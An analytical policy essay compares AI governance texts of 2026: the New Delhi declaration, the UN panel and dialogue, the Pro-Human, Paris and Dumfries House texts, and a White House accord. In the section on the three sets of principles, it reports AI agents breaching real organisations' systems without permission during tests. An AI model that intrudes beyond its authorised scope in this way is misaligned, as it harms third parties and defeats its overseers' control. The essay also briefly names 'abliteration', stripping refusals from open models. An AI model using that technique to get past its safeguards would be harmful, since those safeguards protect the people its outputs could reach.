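The Indian government also announced the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. The participants included Indian developers such as Sarvam and BharatGen. The Asia Group's *The Big Picture* names OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon among the foreign participants. *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026) describes the two promises the participants made.

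One was to publish anonymised, aggregated data on how people use their systems, so that governments and researchers can study the effects on jobs, skills and productivity. The other was to improve the testing of AI systems in languages and cultures that developers have neglected.

AI companies know a great deal about which tasks workers hand over to AI, and governments have little direct information, so it would be useful for companies to share what they know. Better testing in more languages could also make models safer, because a model that refuses to help with a poison in English might comply in Bengali, and a tester who works only in English would miss this. Participants at the 2024 Columbia convening had noticed the same gap in testing.

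But neither of the New Delhi promises covers what a company will do if it finds that a model is dangerous, which was the point of the Seoul commitments. A company could keep both promises and still release a model that helps people make biological weapons.

### The declarations compared with Bletchley's

| Subject | Bletchley, 2023 | Paris, 2025 | New Delhi, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risk | Potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" | Not mentioned | Not mentioned; "potential security aspects" need more study |
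| Loss of control | "Unintended issues of control" | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Testing | Developers of the most capable systems are responsible for safety, including through testing | No request for safety tests; auditing is one subject of the public interest initiative | No request for tests; voluntary sharing of benchmarks |
| Named duties | A "particularly strong responsibility" for those developers; governments to support a research network and meet again | Governments to start a UN panel and dialogue on AI | None for developers; governments to continue cooperating |

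The Bletchley text at least identified a group of companies and said something they should do. In New Delhi the governments recognised the importance of "industry-led voluntary measures" but did not ask the industry to adopt any.

The New Delhi declaration does not contain the words "safety", "risk" or "rights", although human rights appeared in both the Bletchley and Paris texts. People who care about surveillance or discrimination therefore lost as much from the final wording as those who fear losing control of AI.

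Attendees still raised the subject at the summit itself. In his speech there, Sam Altman of OpenAI said that the world might be only a couple of years from early forms of superintelligence. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute told Nolan that people in the corridors had discussed risks "from child safety to national security risks to loss of control" with more urgency than ever, but that none of these had made it into the official outcome.

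### More legitimate, or merely easier to sign?

The best argument for the wider summits is that AI affects countries that have no part in building it. An embassy copy of the New Delhi declaration lists 89 endorsers, the 88 listed on 21 February plus Bangladesh. Of these, 31 are countries that had signed neither the Bletchley nor the Paris text, including Nepal, Ethiopia, Peru and Tanzania. For a health minister in a country with few doctors, a diagnostic program that works only in English is a more immediate problem than a superintelligent machine. A meeting only about superintelligence gives her little reason to attend, or to cooperate later if superintelligence becomes a problem for her country too.

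Rumman Chowdhury, who runs an AI auditing company, defended the summit's slogan, "Welfare for all, Happiness of all", on similar grounds. She told Perrigo that no credible Western summit would have used it, and that it made happiness and welfare respectable subjects in discussions of AI. Tech Policy Press' *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits* says efforts to involve more participants brought equity and national sovereignty into the debate, but adds that groups outside government and business still had limited influence on the outcome.

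This was a real change in the agenda, but the declaration does little for the countries it was supposed to help. Nolan notes that the United States and China control roughly 90% of the world's AI computing infrastructure, which the declaration does not mention. No government used the text to promise another country any computing power, money or models. The declaration offers workers retraining but does not mention that they may lose their jobs, even though India has a vast software workforce and companies at the summit were promoting tools that write software.

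Membership widened, but seven countries that signed in Paris, including Nigeria and South Africa, are not on the New Delhi list.

The AI Now Institute regards the broad support as a bad sign. Amba Kak, its co-executive director, told the newspaper Dawn that the declaration was "another round of generic voluntary promises". She argued that if the United States would sign it after refusing to sign in Paris, the AI industry must approve of it. The institute's *Reframing Impact* describes how the original vision of a safety summit was diluted as the hosts shifted their emphasis to action and then to impact. The institute would rather hear from workers who label data for AI systems and communities resisting new data centres.

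Amnesty International also wanted binding rules. JURIST's *India AI Impact Summit draws criticism* (2026) reports Amnesty's warning that voluntary pledges cannot protect people from predictive policing, biometric surveillance and automated decisions about welfare. Brakel's complaint overlaps with these criticisms on child safety, but he also wanted the governments to address national security and loss of control. The critics agree that the text lacks substance, but not on what it should have included.

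Stuart Russell was more forgiving. He told Dawn that the commitments were "not completely inconsequential" and that the most important thing was that there were any at all. He hoped they would start a process leading to binding agreements.

The United States' behaviour supports Kak's suspicion. The Paris statement made coordinated international governance a priority and called for attention to human rights and gender equality. The New Delhi text drops these and twice promises respect for national sovereignty or national laws. Michael Kratsios, who led the American delegation, said on 20 February that "we totally reject global governance of AI", but he evidently saw no conflict with the declaration, which his government had endorsed by the next day.

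Britain's signature is even more revealing, because both of its stated objections to the Paris statement apply more strongly to the New Delhi one, which has less on governance and does not mention national security. Britain may have had other reasons for refusing in Paris, or may have decided by 2026 that a text with so little in it was not worth quarrelling over with the host. Russia and Ukraine both endorsed the New Delhi statement, as did Iran and Israel.

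The larger number of countries may not be why the New Delhi declaration had so little content. The Takshashila Institution, an Indian research centre, thinks that agreement among 89 parties inevitably produced broad and generic themes. But UNESCO's much larger membership had agreed on a text against social scoring and mass surveillance. The American government also changed in January 2025, between the Seoul and Paris summits, and the new one was hostile to international rules on AI. If India had invited only the 28 countries that were at Bletchley, it would still have needed American consent to a sentence about catastrophic risk. A host that wants both an American signature and a record number of signatures has a strong reason to leave such a sentence out.

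### A summit with two tracks

Velasco and colleagues had foreseen some of this before the Paris summit and proposed two tracks, one for advanced AI and one for its public benefits. They accepted that each host would want to choose its own topics, but pointed out that no other forum focused on the most capable systems.

The members of the first track would be countries with strong AI industries, legal authority over leading developers, expert staff or relevant regulation. The main AI companies would also attend, possibly as observers. The proposal names 15 countries and the European Union as possible members. The second track would have a much longer guest list, and the host would set its agenda.

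Velasco and colleagues wanted the first track's members to choose each host two years ahead, so that the track would keep going from one summit to the next. The previous, current and next hosts would draw up a shared plan, with help from a small permanent staff. Governments would save their political declarations mainly for this track.

India could then have launched its charter on access in New Delhi with 90 or more governments, while a smaller group negotiated a separate text on testing or loss of control. The smaller group would not have had to weaken its text to get signatures for the charter.

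The obvious objection is that the smaller group would make decisions about dangers that affect everyone. None of the 16 suggested members is in Africa or Latin America, although Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda, Brazil and Chile all attended the Bletchley summit. An AI-assisted attack on hospitals could do the most damage in countries with the weakest defences, and those countries would have no say in the rules meant to prevent it. Velasco and colleagues recognise that the group could look like a rich countries' club. They reply that a small group can reach practical agreements, and that poorer countries already take part in the institutions that deal with AI more broadly. The second point is less persuasive because those institutions do not cover advanced AI, which is why the group was proposed.

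A small group also works only if its most powerful members want an agreement. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace told Perrigo that frontier development is so concentrated in the United States, with a little in China, that nothing forces a global conversation. That concentration is a good reason to keep the first track small, but it also means that a government that totally rejects global governance could block the small group as easily as it could block a summit of 90.

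### The United Nations panel and dialogue

The United Nations, by contrast, invites every country. In the Global Digital Compact of 2024, its members agreed to set up a scientific panel on AI and a regular dialogue on AI governance. The Paris signatories repeated that commitment.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members from every region, who serve as individuals and not for a government or company. Its co-chairs are Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize. Its preliminary report (2026) lists members including researchers from Ethiopia, Burkina Faso, Uganda and Cabo Verde, as well as Yutaka Matsuo, who was at Asilomar in 2017.

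The panel published that report on 1 July 2026. It warned that safeguards cannot keep pace with AI systems' growing capabilities, according to IISD, a research institute that follows UN negotiations. The report makes no policy recommendations. Bengio explained that these would politicise and "pollute" the panel's work, according to Global Issues' *UN Artificial Intelligence Panel Launches Report Ahead of Global Conference* (2026).

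He also leads the *International AI Safety Report*, which follows the same rule. Governments now have two scientific assessments that share a leader, so agreement between them is weaker confirmation than if entirely separate groups had written them. The UN panel's task is broader, though, because it covers AI's effects on economies and societies as well as its dangers.

The first Global Dialogue on AI Governance opened in Geneva five days after the panel reported. It drew more than 3,000 participants over two days, with delegations from 163 countries and more than 60 ministers, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published*. El Salvador's and Estonia's ambassadors to the United Nations chaired the meeting.

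The session produced a summary by the two chairs. UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* sets out the four areas in which they saw views converging:

- AI holds great promise, provided that countries weigh its opportunities against its risks and build the capacity to use it.
- Gaps in computing power, data, skills and institutions determine which countries can develop, govern and benefit from AI.
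- Developers and governments must respect human rights throughout the life of an AI system, and especially protect children.
- No government, company or institution can govern AI alone.

The chairs thus restored human rights, which the New Delhi declaration had left out five months earlier. But their four areas did not include loss of control, although governments had just received the panel's warning about safeguards and the United Nations had listed red lines among its priorities for the meeting. The UN chairs' four points, which hardly any government would dispute, were also more cautious than the British hosts' summary of Bletchley.

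In an assessment published in August 2026, Urvashi Aneja and Aarushi Gupta of the Digital Futures Lab, an Indian research group, still saw the dialogue as a rare opportunity when other chances for international cooperation were shrinking. It has a practical advantage over the summits because it doesn't depend on finding a new host each year who is interested in the subject. The second session will be in New York in May 2027, and the next summit in the Bletchley series is due in Geneva the same year.

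## Three sets of principles written in 2026

In the summer of 2026, two leading laboratories found that their AI agents had broken into real computer systems without permission. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July during a test of hacking ability, and METR found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part. Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). That September, in an essay titled *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei called for the industry to coordinate the pace of progress, and Sam Altman agreed. These events help to explain two texts from the end of the year, the Paris Declaration on AI safety and security and the Dumfries House Principles, but not the Pro-Human AI Declaration, which came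 out in March and contains much stricter demands.

### A coalition without the laboratories

More than 40 organisations have endorsed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), whose stated purpose is to keep people in charge of AI. They include:

- trade union bodies, among them the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the technology institute of the AFL-CIO, the main American union federation
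- faith groups such as the Congress of Christian Leaders and the G20 Interfaith Forum Association
- family-policy and parents' groups such as the Institute for Family Studies and Parents RISE!
- political and consumer campaigners such as Common Cause, Public Citizen and Progressive Democrats of America
- groups that campaign on AI risk, such as ControlAI, Pause AI and the Future of Life Institute (FLI)

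None of the companies that build the most capable models is among them. The 2017 Asilomar conference, by contrast, included 18 people from Google and DeepMind but no trade union officials. In 2023, unions complained that Britain had left them out of the Bletchley summit.

The declaration would prohibit developing superintelligence until certain conditions hold, and it would ban designs for self-improving AI systems. Unions and churches have therefore endorsed demands about the most speculative part of the subject. This is further evidence that a convener can consult more widely without having to drop long-term issues. The evidence is limited, because endorsing a finished text takes much less thought than writing one, and a union's endorsement does not show how many of its members care about superintelligence.

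The prohibition follows the approach of a 30-word statement that FLI organised in October 2025. The Independent's *Prince Harry, Meghan join call for ban on development of AI 'superintelligence'* quotes it in full. The signatories wanted a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus" that developers would do it safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". FLI recruited signatories well beyond its usual supporters, including the conservative commentators Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck, and Susan Rice, President Obama's former national security adviser. Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and the actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt, who had all attended Asilomar, also signed.

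Asilomar principle 23 and the 2025 statement both set conditions for building superintelligence, but they have different defaults. Suppose a laboratory is ready to train a system that it expects to surpass people in almost every field, and 70% of the specialists who have studied the plan think the laboratory can control the system. Under principle 23, the laboratory can go ahead if it believes it is serving widely shared ideals, and its critics have to show that it is wrong. The 2025 statement would require it to wait, since 70% is hardly a broad consensus.

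The newer wording is still vague. If 90% of the specialists agreed, they might well argue about whether that was a consensus, and the statement does not name anyone to judge. But doubt about the wording now delays the project, whereas in 2017 it would have let the project continue.

Russell denied that the 2025 statement was a ban or moratorium "in the usual sense" and called it a proposal to require adequate safety measures for a technology that its own developers think could cause human extinction. That defence depends on whether anyone could ever meet the conditions. If a sizeable minority of scientists believe that nobody can prove a superintelligent system safe, a temporary prohibition could last indefinitely. People who oppose superintelligence in principle may like the wording for that reason, while people who want to build it safely may like it because it allows development once the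 conditions are met. The statement is therefore as much an incompletely theorized agreement as any of the Asilomar principles.

A ban on self-improving designs would give laboratories a strong reason to dispute what counts as self-improvement. Under Asilomar principle 22, a laboratory can admit that its system improves itself and claim that its safety measures are strict, but under a ban the same admission would end the project. Suppose a model adjusts the settings for training its successor overnight, and an engineer approves the changes each morning. The laboratory would describe this as an engineer using a tool, while a critic would call it self-improvement with human approval. To apply the ban, a regulator would have to decide how much the engineer must understand before the approval counts.

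### The Paris Declaration

On 9 November 2026 President Emmanuel Macron of France held a remote meeting with heads of government and company executives, Libnanews (2026) reports. They signed the Paris Declaration the same day. The declaration is separate from the statement that Britain refused to sign at the Paris summit of February 2025.

The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) named six states as signatories: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published the next day, added Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. Ten companies appear on at least one of the two lists: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia. Canada's list also named four civil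 society signatories, including LawZero, which Bengio founded to develop safer AI.

The United States and China are on neither list, though most of the leading developers are based there. Google, Meta, Amazon, Nvidia and xAI are also missing. The declaration remains open to new endorsements.

Some promises bind every signatory and others only governments or developers.

| Subject | Who promises | What they promise | How the wording limits it |
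|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | All | A common framework for testing models, and a public collection of non-sensitive results | No date for either |
| Outside testing | Developers | To support testing by qualified independent evaluators | "Where appropriate", in proportion to the risk, and consistent with "existing practices" |
| Known risks | Developers | To disclose what their models can do, their limitations and their known risks | No set form or deadline |
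| Shutdown | Developers | To build mechanisms that can shut a model down, including during training and internal use | Only for operations "within their control" |
| Incident reporting | All | To share information and set up early warnings | They "recognize the value" of better reporting, and of exploring whether a new mechanism would help |
| Whistleblowers | Governments | Confidential channels for employees and others, without fear of retaliation | For concerns about systemic risks, on reasonable grounds |
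| Liability | Governments | They recognise that laws should settle who is responsible for large-scale damage, including across borders | No promise to pass such a law |

The shutdown promise best addresses the problem that alarmed people that summer. Earlier commitments mostly concerned what a company does before it releases a model, but OpenAI was still testing the agents that attacked Hugging Face. If a company keeps this promise, its engineers will be able to stop agents that start attacking someone else's website during training.

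However, the declaration does not specify when engineers must use the switch, how quickly they must notice a problem, or who can give the order. A company could install a switch, decide that an incident was too minor to justify using it, and still keep its promise. The scientists who met at Ditchley Park in 2023 had gone further by demanding an immediate shutdown whenever a system crossed a red line.

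No switch works on a model that other people have downloaded. The developers acknowledged a related danger, "abliteration", or altering a published model so that it no longer refuses harmful requests. They agreed that somebody should address it, but also that open models have benefits worth preserving. Mistral and Black Forest Labs publish models and Hugging Face hosts them, so fewer developers would probably have signed the declaration if it had demanded an end to publishing.

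Another clause commits the signatories to "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities have established or recognised, under those authorities' oversight and with independent evaluation. This is less strict than it sounds, because it adds only a public promise to an existing duty where authorities have adopted demanding standards, and gives developers nothing to comply with where they have adopted none. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, stressed after the meeting that states could take different approaches to overseeing models.

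Neither the declaration nor the French presidency's announcement contains a timetable or sanctions. The lack of dates is a step back from Seoul, where the companies accepted a deadline for their safety frameworks. In other ways the Paris text goes beyond the Bletchley Declaration, which only governments signed. Companies signed the Paris text alongside governments, and it identifies loss of control as a risk that their common tests should cover.

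### The King's meeting and the confidential draft

King Charles convened his meeting in September 2026 at Dumfries House, the headquarters of his charity, the King's Foundation. Representatives of civil society, the technology industry and government attended, according to *The Dumfries House Principles on Artificial Intelligence published* (D'Cruz, 2026). The guests included Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, which makes most of the chips for advanced AI. Their task was to consider whether they could jointly champion a set of principles.

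The King asked the executives whether people needed "sufficient means of control before it is all too late". Freedom Bunker's *‘Little Time To Lose’* (2026) reports that Huang's answer relied on each company to deploy its models safely instead of on a coordinated pause. A few days later Huang told the journalist Ezra Klein that if laboratories could not make their models safe, "we have to shut the labs down". The two remarks are consistent only if somebody can tell when a laboratory has failed, and a laboratory that judges its own safety has little reason to conclude that it has.

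After the meeting, the Ditchley Foundation developed the text with the participants in confidential discussions. According to its launch statement, the foundation had already convened a discussion with Berkeley before the Bletchley summit, with Chinese participants and leading AI researchers. That discussion appears to have been the first of the scientists' dialogues on AI safety. The King told guests at the launch that he had heard of a robust debate and some disagreement, according to Infobae's *Google, Nvidia, OpenAI y Anthropic acordaron con el rey Carlos III* (2026). But the foundation's statement does not mention a vote or any other decision rule, so outsiders cannot tell which sentences of the Dumfries House text everyone liked and which a few people merely tolerated. FLI, by contrast, told the public that each Asilomar principle had 90% support.

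The ten principles, in paraphrase, are:

1. AI is an essential engine of human progress.
2. Prudence at the frontier is common sense.
3. AI must serve human beings and the environment.
4. Power brings responsibility, and nobody should hold it without being accountable.
5. Human beings must remain accountable where the stakes are highest.
6. The principles apply in the physical world as well as the digital one.
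7. AI should be safe, honest and transparent by design.
8. People should share AI's benefits and burdens fairly.
9. AI can and should create more opportunities for fulfilling work.
10. AI can and should widen the benefits of education for young and disadvantaged people.

Parts of the text are more specific than these headings, which hardly anyone would object to. Under one clause, only people may decide to kill or convict someone, or to deny someone care or liberty, and they must actually make the decision rather than approve it as a formality. A hospital would clearly breach this clause if it used a program to decide who gets a scarce treatment and had a doctor approve 300 of the program's decisions an hour, which leaves her 12 seconds for each patient. The equivalent Asilomar principle, on human control, requires only that people choose whether and how to delegate decisions, so the hospital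 could satisfy it by choosing to buy the program.

The text also refers to red lines on biological weapons, AI systems that replicate themselves, and attacks on critical systems. The scientists who met in Beijing in 2024 had proposed red lines on much the same subjects. However, the Dumfries House text leaves these limits to a future international agreement. Until governments reach one, a company that helped write the principles can endorse the idea of a red line on self-replication without accepting any particular limit on its own models. The text includes a demand that anyone who develops dangerous capabilities without safeguards be held to account, but no method for doing so.

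The Ditchley Foundation names Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon among the contributors. Newsit's Greek report *Βασιλιάς Κάρολος* notes that the principles are not legally binding on the companies, which signed no formal document. Press reports still describe the companies as having agreed to the principles. Freedom Bunker reports that royal sources told the Press Association that the companies had shown voluntary support by helping with the draft and coming to the reception.

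Signatures would have shown who accepted which text, though they would not have made the principles enforceable in court. If one of these companies later lets a program decide who receives medical care, its managers can truthfully say that they took part in a discussion but never adopted the resulting principles. The text also has no reporting requirement, so outsiders would have to find out about the program some other way.

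The foundation says its aim is to provide human values and limits for judging future choices, and that it did not set out "to prescribe a regulatory system". The King said the principles were not, and were not meant to be, the final word, according to LBC's *King warns ‘little time to lose’ to protect humanity from AI threats*. He hopes they will form the basis of a later charter, nicknamed "Machina Carta".

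### First reactions to the Dumfries House Principles

The available reactions date from the launch on 4 December, and most come from a friendly audience of people who helped with the principles or were guests at Buckingham Palace.

Khaleej Times' *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026) reports that Hassabis valued the initiative because it "looks beyond regulation" to questions about values and international cooperation. A critic might find this worrying, since a company that dislikes regulation has good reason to prefer discussing values. But the Associated Press says Hassabis also warned that the time to get the science right was getting shorter, and that safety and security research needed an order of magnitude more resources and talent. George Osborne, who runs OpenAI's work with governments, said that safety should set the pace of progress, though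 neither his statement nor Hassabis's warning commits a company to a particular step.

John Lazar, president of the Royal Academy of Engineering, welcomed the principles and described the work they leave to engineers. He said somebody has to be accountable for a system at every stage, from design to retirement, and engineers have to test it, monitor it as it changes, and be able to intervene when it goes wrong.

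Russell also welcomed the principles but criticised governments. He told the BBC that recent cyberattacks showed companies could not keep deciding alone what happens. Companies warn that their own products carry existential risks, he added, while governments offer them tax breaks and data centres. His argument is a reason to want something stronger than a text that companies helped to write but did not sign.

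### How the wording has changed since Asilomar

| | Asilomar, 2017 | Pro-Human Declaration | Paris Declaration | Dumfries House Principles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence | Only for widely shared ideals and everyone's benefit | Prohibited until stated conditions hold | Not mentioned | AI's "ultimate form" is an open question |
| Self-improvement and self-replication | Allowed under strict measures | Self-improving designs banned | Not mentioned, though tests should cover loss of control | A red line on self-replication needs an international agreement |
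| Who must act | Mostly unstated | By implication governments, since only they can enforce a prohibition | Governments and developers, with some separate duties | Developers must address "potential existential risks", and governments would have to agree on red lines |
| The laboratories' part | Staff voted as individuals | None among the endorsing organisations | Some signed as companies | Several helped to draft, and none signed |

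The Paris Declaration is the clearest about who must act. In 2017 Hassabis could sign the Asilomar list without committing DeepMind to anything, but in Paris the companies themselves signed, and the sentence about shutdown mechanisms has developers as its subject. This clarity came with a narrower scope. The governments and companies concentrated on measures that existing testing teams could carry out, and did not address whether anyone should build superintelligence.

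The Ditchley Foundation leaves that question aside. It lists AI's ultimate form, and what it would mean for people no longer to be the only source of advanced intelligence, among the matters that its principles cannot resolve. Hassabis addressed part of it in his speech at the launch, where he argued that developers should build AI as a tool for science and human progress, not as an autonomous or conscious entity to which people hand over control. The principles do not include this view. The other contributors may have disagreed with it, or they may have thought the distinction between a tool and an autonomous entity too unclear to be useful, since a tool that carries out month-long projects by itself is already fairly autonomous.

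The Pro-Human Declaration is the only one of the three that answers the question. It also departs furthest from the Asilomar principles on self-improvement, which the 2017 attendees were willing to allow with precautions. FLI convened the 2017 conference and has now endorsed the declaration's ban on self-improvement, so the difference is partly a change in FLI's own position. In 2017 it wanted a list that laboratory leaders would sign, but by 2025 it was recruiting people who did not work for the laboratories.

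### Do the laboratories weaken the texts they help to write?

Of the three texts, the declaration that no leading laboratory endorsed has the strictest demands, and the principles that laboratories helped to draft have the weakest. Earlier texts show the same pattern. Industry representatives had the red lines removed from the European Commission's guidelines in 2019, and none of the scientists who first demanded immediate shutdowns, in 2023, listed a leading AI company as an employer.

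Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft signed the Paris Declaration and contributed to the Dumfries House Principles, but the Declaration is more demanding in several respects. In Seoul, companies had even promised not to develop a model if they could not keep its risks below their own thresholds. Laboratories will therefore accept fairly specific duties, at least when a government asks and the duties resemble what their safety teams already do. The King asked instead for a statement of shared values, and almost any group of guests would probably have given him a general text.

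It is also easier to make demands of other people. A teachers' union gives up nothing if laboratories stop developing superintelligence, whereas the laboratories would lose the main project for which they have raised money. The union can therefore be franker, but it is also less likely to notice when a demand is impractical. An engineer who has to build the shutdown switch will ask what "shut down" means for a model running in 20 data centres. Her employer may want a convenient answer, but the text will be worse if nobody asks.

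Strictness also has to be weighed against the chance that anyone complies. Suppose a strict text would prevent 100 dangerous experiments if every laboratory followed it, but only 1% of them actually stop because of it. A weaker text would prevent only ten with full compliance, but half of those stop, so it prevents five experiments rather than one. These figures are invented, and they leave out the effect a strict text may have on how other proposals are seen. Once unions, churches and well-known scientists have demanded a prohibition, a law requiring outside inspections may look moderate to a legislator who would otherwise have thought it extreme.

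A researcher would need successive drafts and the comments on them to measure the laboratories' influence directly. Thomas Metzinger's account of the European group comes close to such a record, because he described what he had proposed and who wanted it removed. The Dumfries House discussions were confidential, so outsiders cannot check whether a company had a sentence deleted. In September, Huang opposed a coordinated pause, and none of the ten principles calls for one, but nobody may have proposed one.

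### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, between the King's first meeting and the Paris Declaration, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Forbes' *White House releases 'Accord' between billionaire AI execs* (2026), the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) describes it as voluntary and legally unenforceable, though Trump called it "morally binding".

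Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI were among the companies that signed the accord but not the Paris Declaration. Only Anthropic and OpenAI signed both texts and contributed to the Dumfries House Principles. For the other companies, the convener may have mattered more than the content. An American firm has stronger reasons to accept an invitation from its own president, who can influence its contracts, export licences and regulation, than one from the president of France.

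Unlike the other three texts, the accord also deals with how a company supervises itself rather than what its models may do. Outsiders can check fairly easily whether a company has appointed an auditor, but they can't do the same for "prudence at the frontier". An auditor still needs a standard, however. If a company's own policy allows it to train self-improving systems with light precautions, an honest auditor could confirm that the company had followed its policy. The demands in the Pro-Human Declaration could serve as a standard, and the accord would provide auditors to check whether companies meet it, but the two groups of signatories share only a concern about superintelligence.

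Trump promised to name someone to oversee the accord. Five days after the signing, Gizmodo reported that he had chosen Jay Clayton to lead what Trump called a "Super Intelligence Force".

### The plan for Manchester

Britain wants to turn the discussion into an agreement between governments. On 30 November 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee that AI had reached a tipping point and might escape human control. Britain takes over the G20 presidency in January 2027. Burnham aims to use the year to negotiate a global agreement on AI, which leaders would ratify at their Manchester summit in November 2027, according to Gulf News' *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil 10 principles*. He had already raised the idea at the Paris meeting, where he also offered the expertise of Britain's AI Security Institute.

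The reports do not make clear what kind of agreement he wants. The word "ratify" suggests a treaty, but leaders at a G20 summit normally endorse a joint declaration, which is soft law. A treaty would usually need approval in each country afterwards, and the Council of Europe's convention shows how long that can take.

Burnham can draw on the Paris Declaration, which contains wording on evaluation, incidents and shutdown that his government has already signed. He can also use the Dumfries House text, which several of the leading American companies helped to write and which identifies three subjects for international red lines. Ollie Ilott, who heads the prime minister's AI taskforce, was among the guests at the palace, so British officials know both the text and the people behind it.

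The harder problem is that the G20 works by consensus, so any member can block a text. Only four of its 19 member countries (Britain, Canada, France and Japan) appear on the published lists of Paris signatories. The other 15 include the United States, China, India and Russia. The American government told the New Delhi summit in February 2026 that it totally rejected global governance of AI.

Burnham could seek a general statement that people must remain in control of AI, which all the members might accept. He could instead press for tests, incident reports and red lines, and risk no agreement in Manchester. He might also follow the two-track proposal for the AI summits, asking every member to endorse the general statement and a smaller group to sign the specific commitments. That would keep the commitments from being weakened, but unless the United States and China joined the smaller group,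 its rules would not cover most of the laboratories that build the most capable models.
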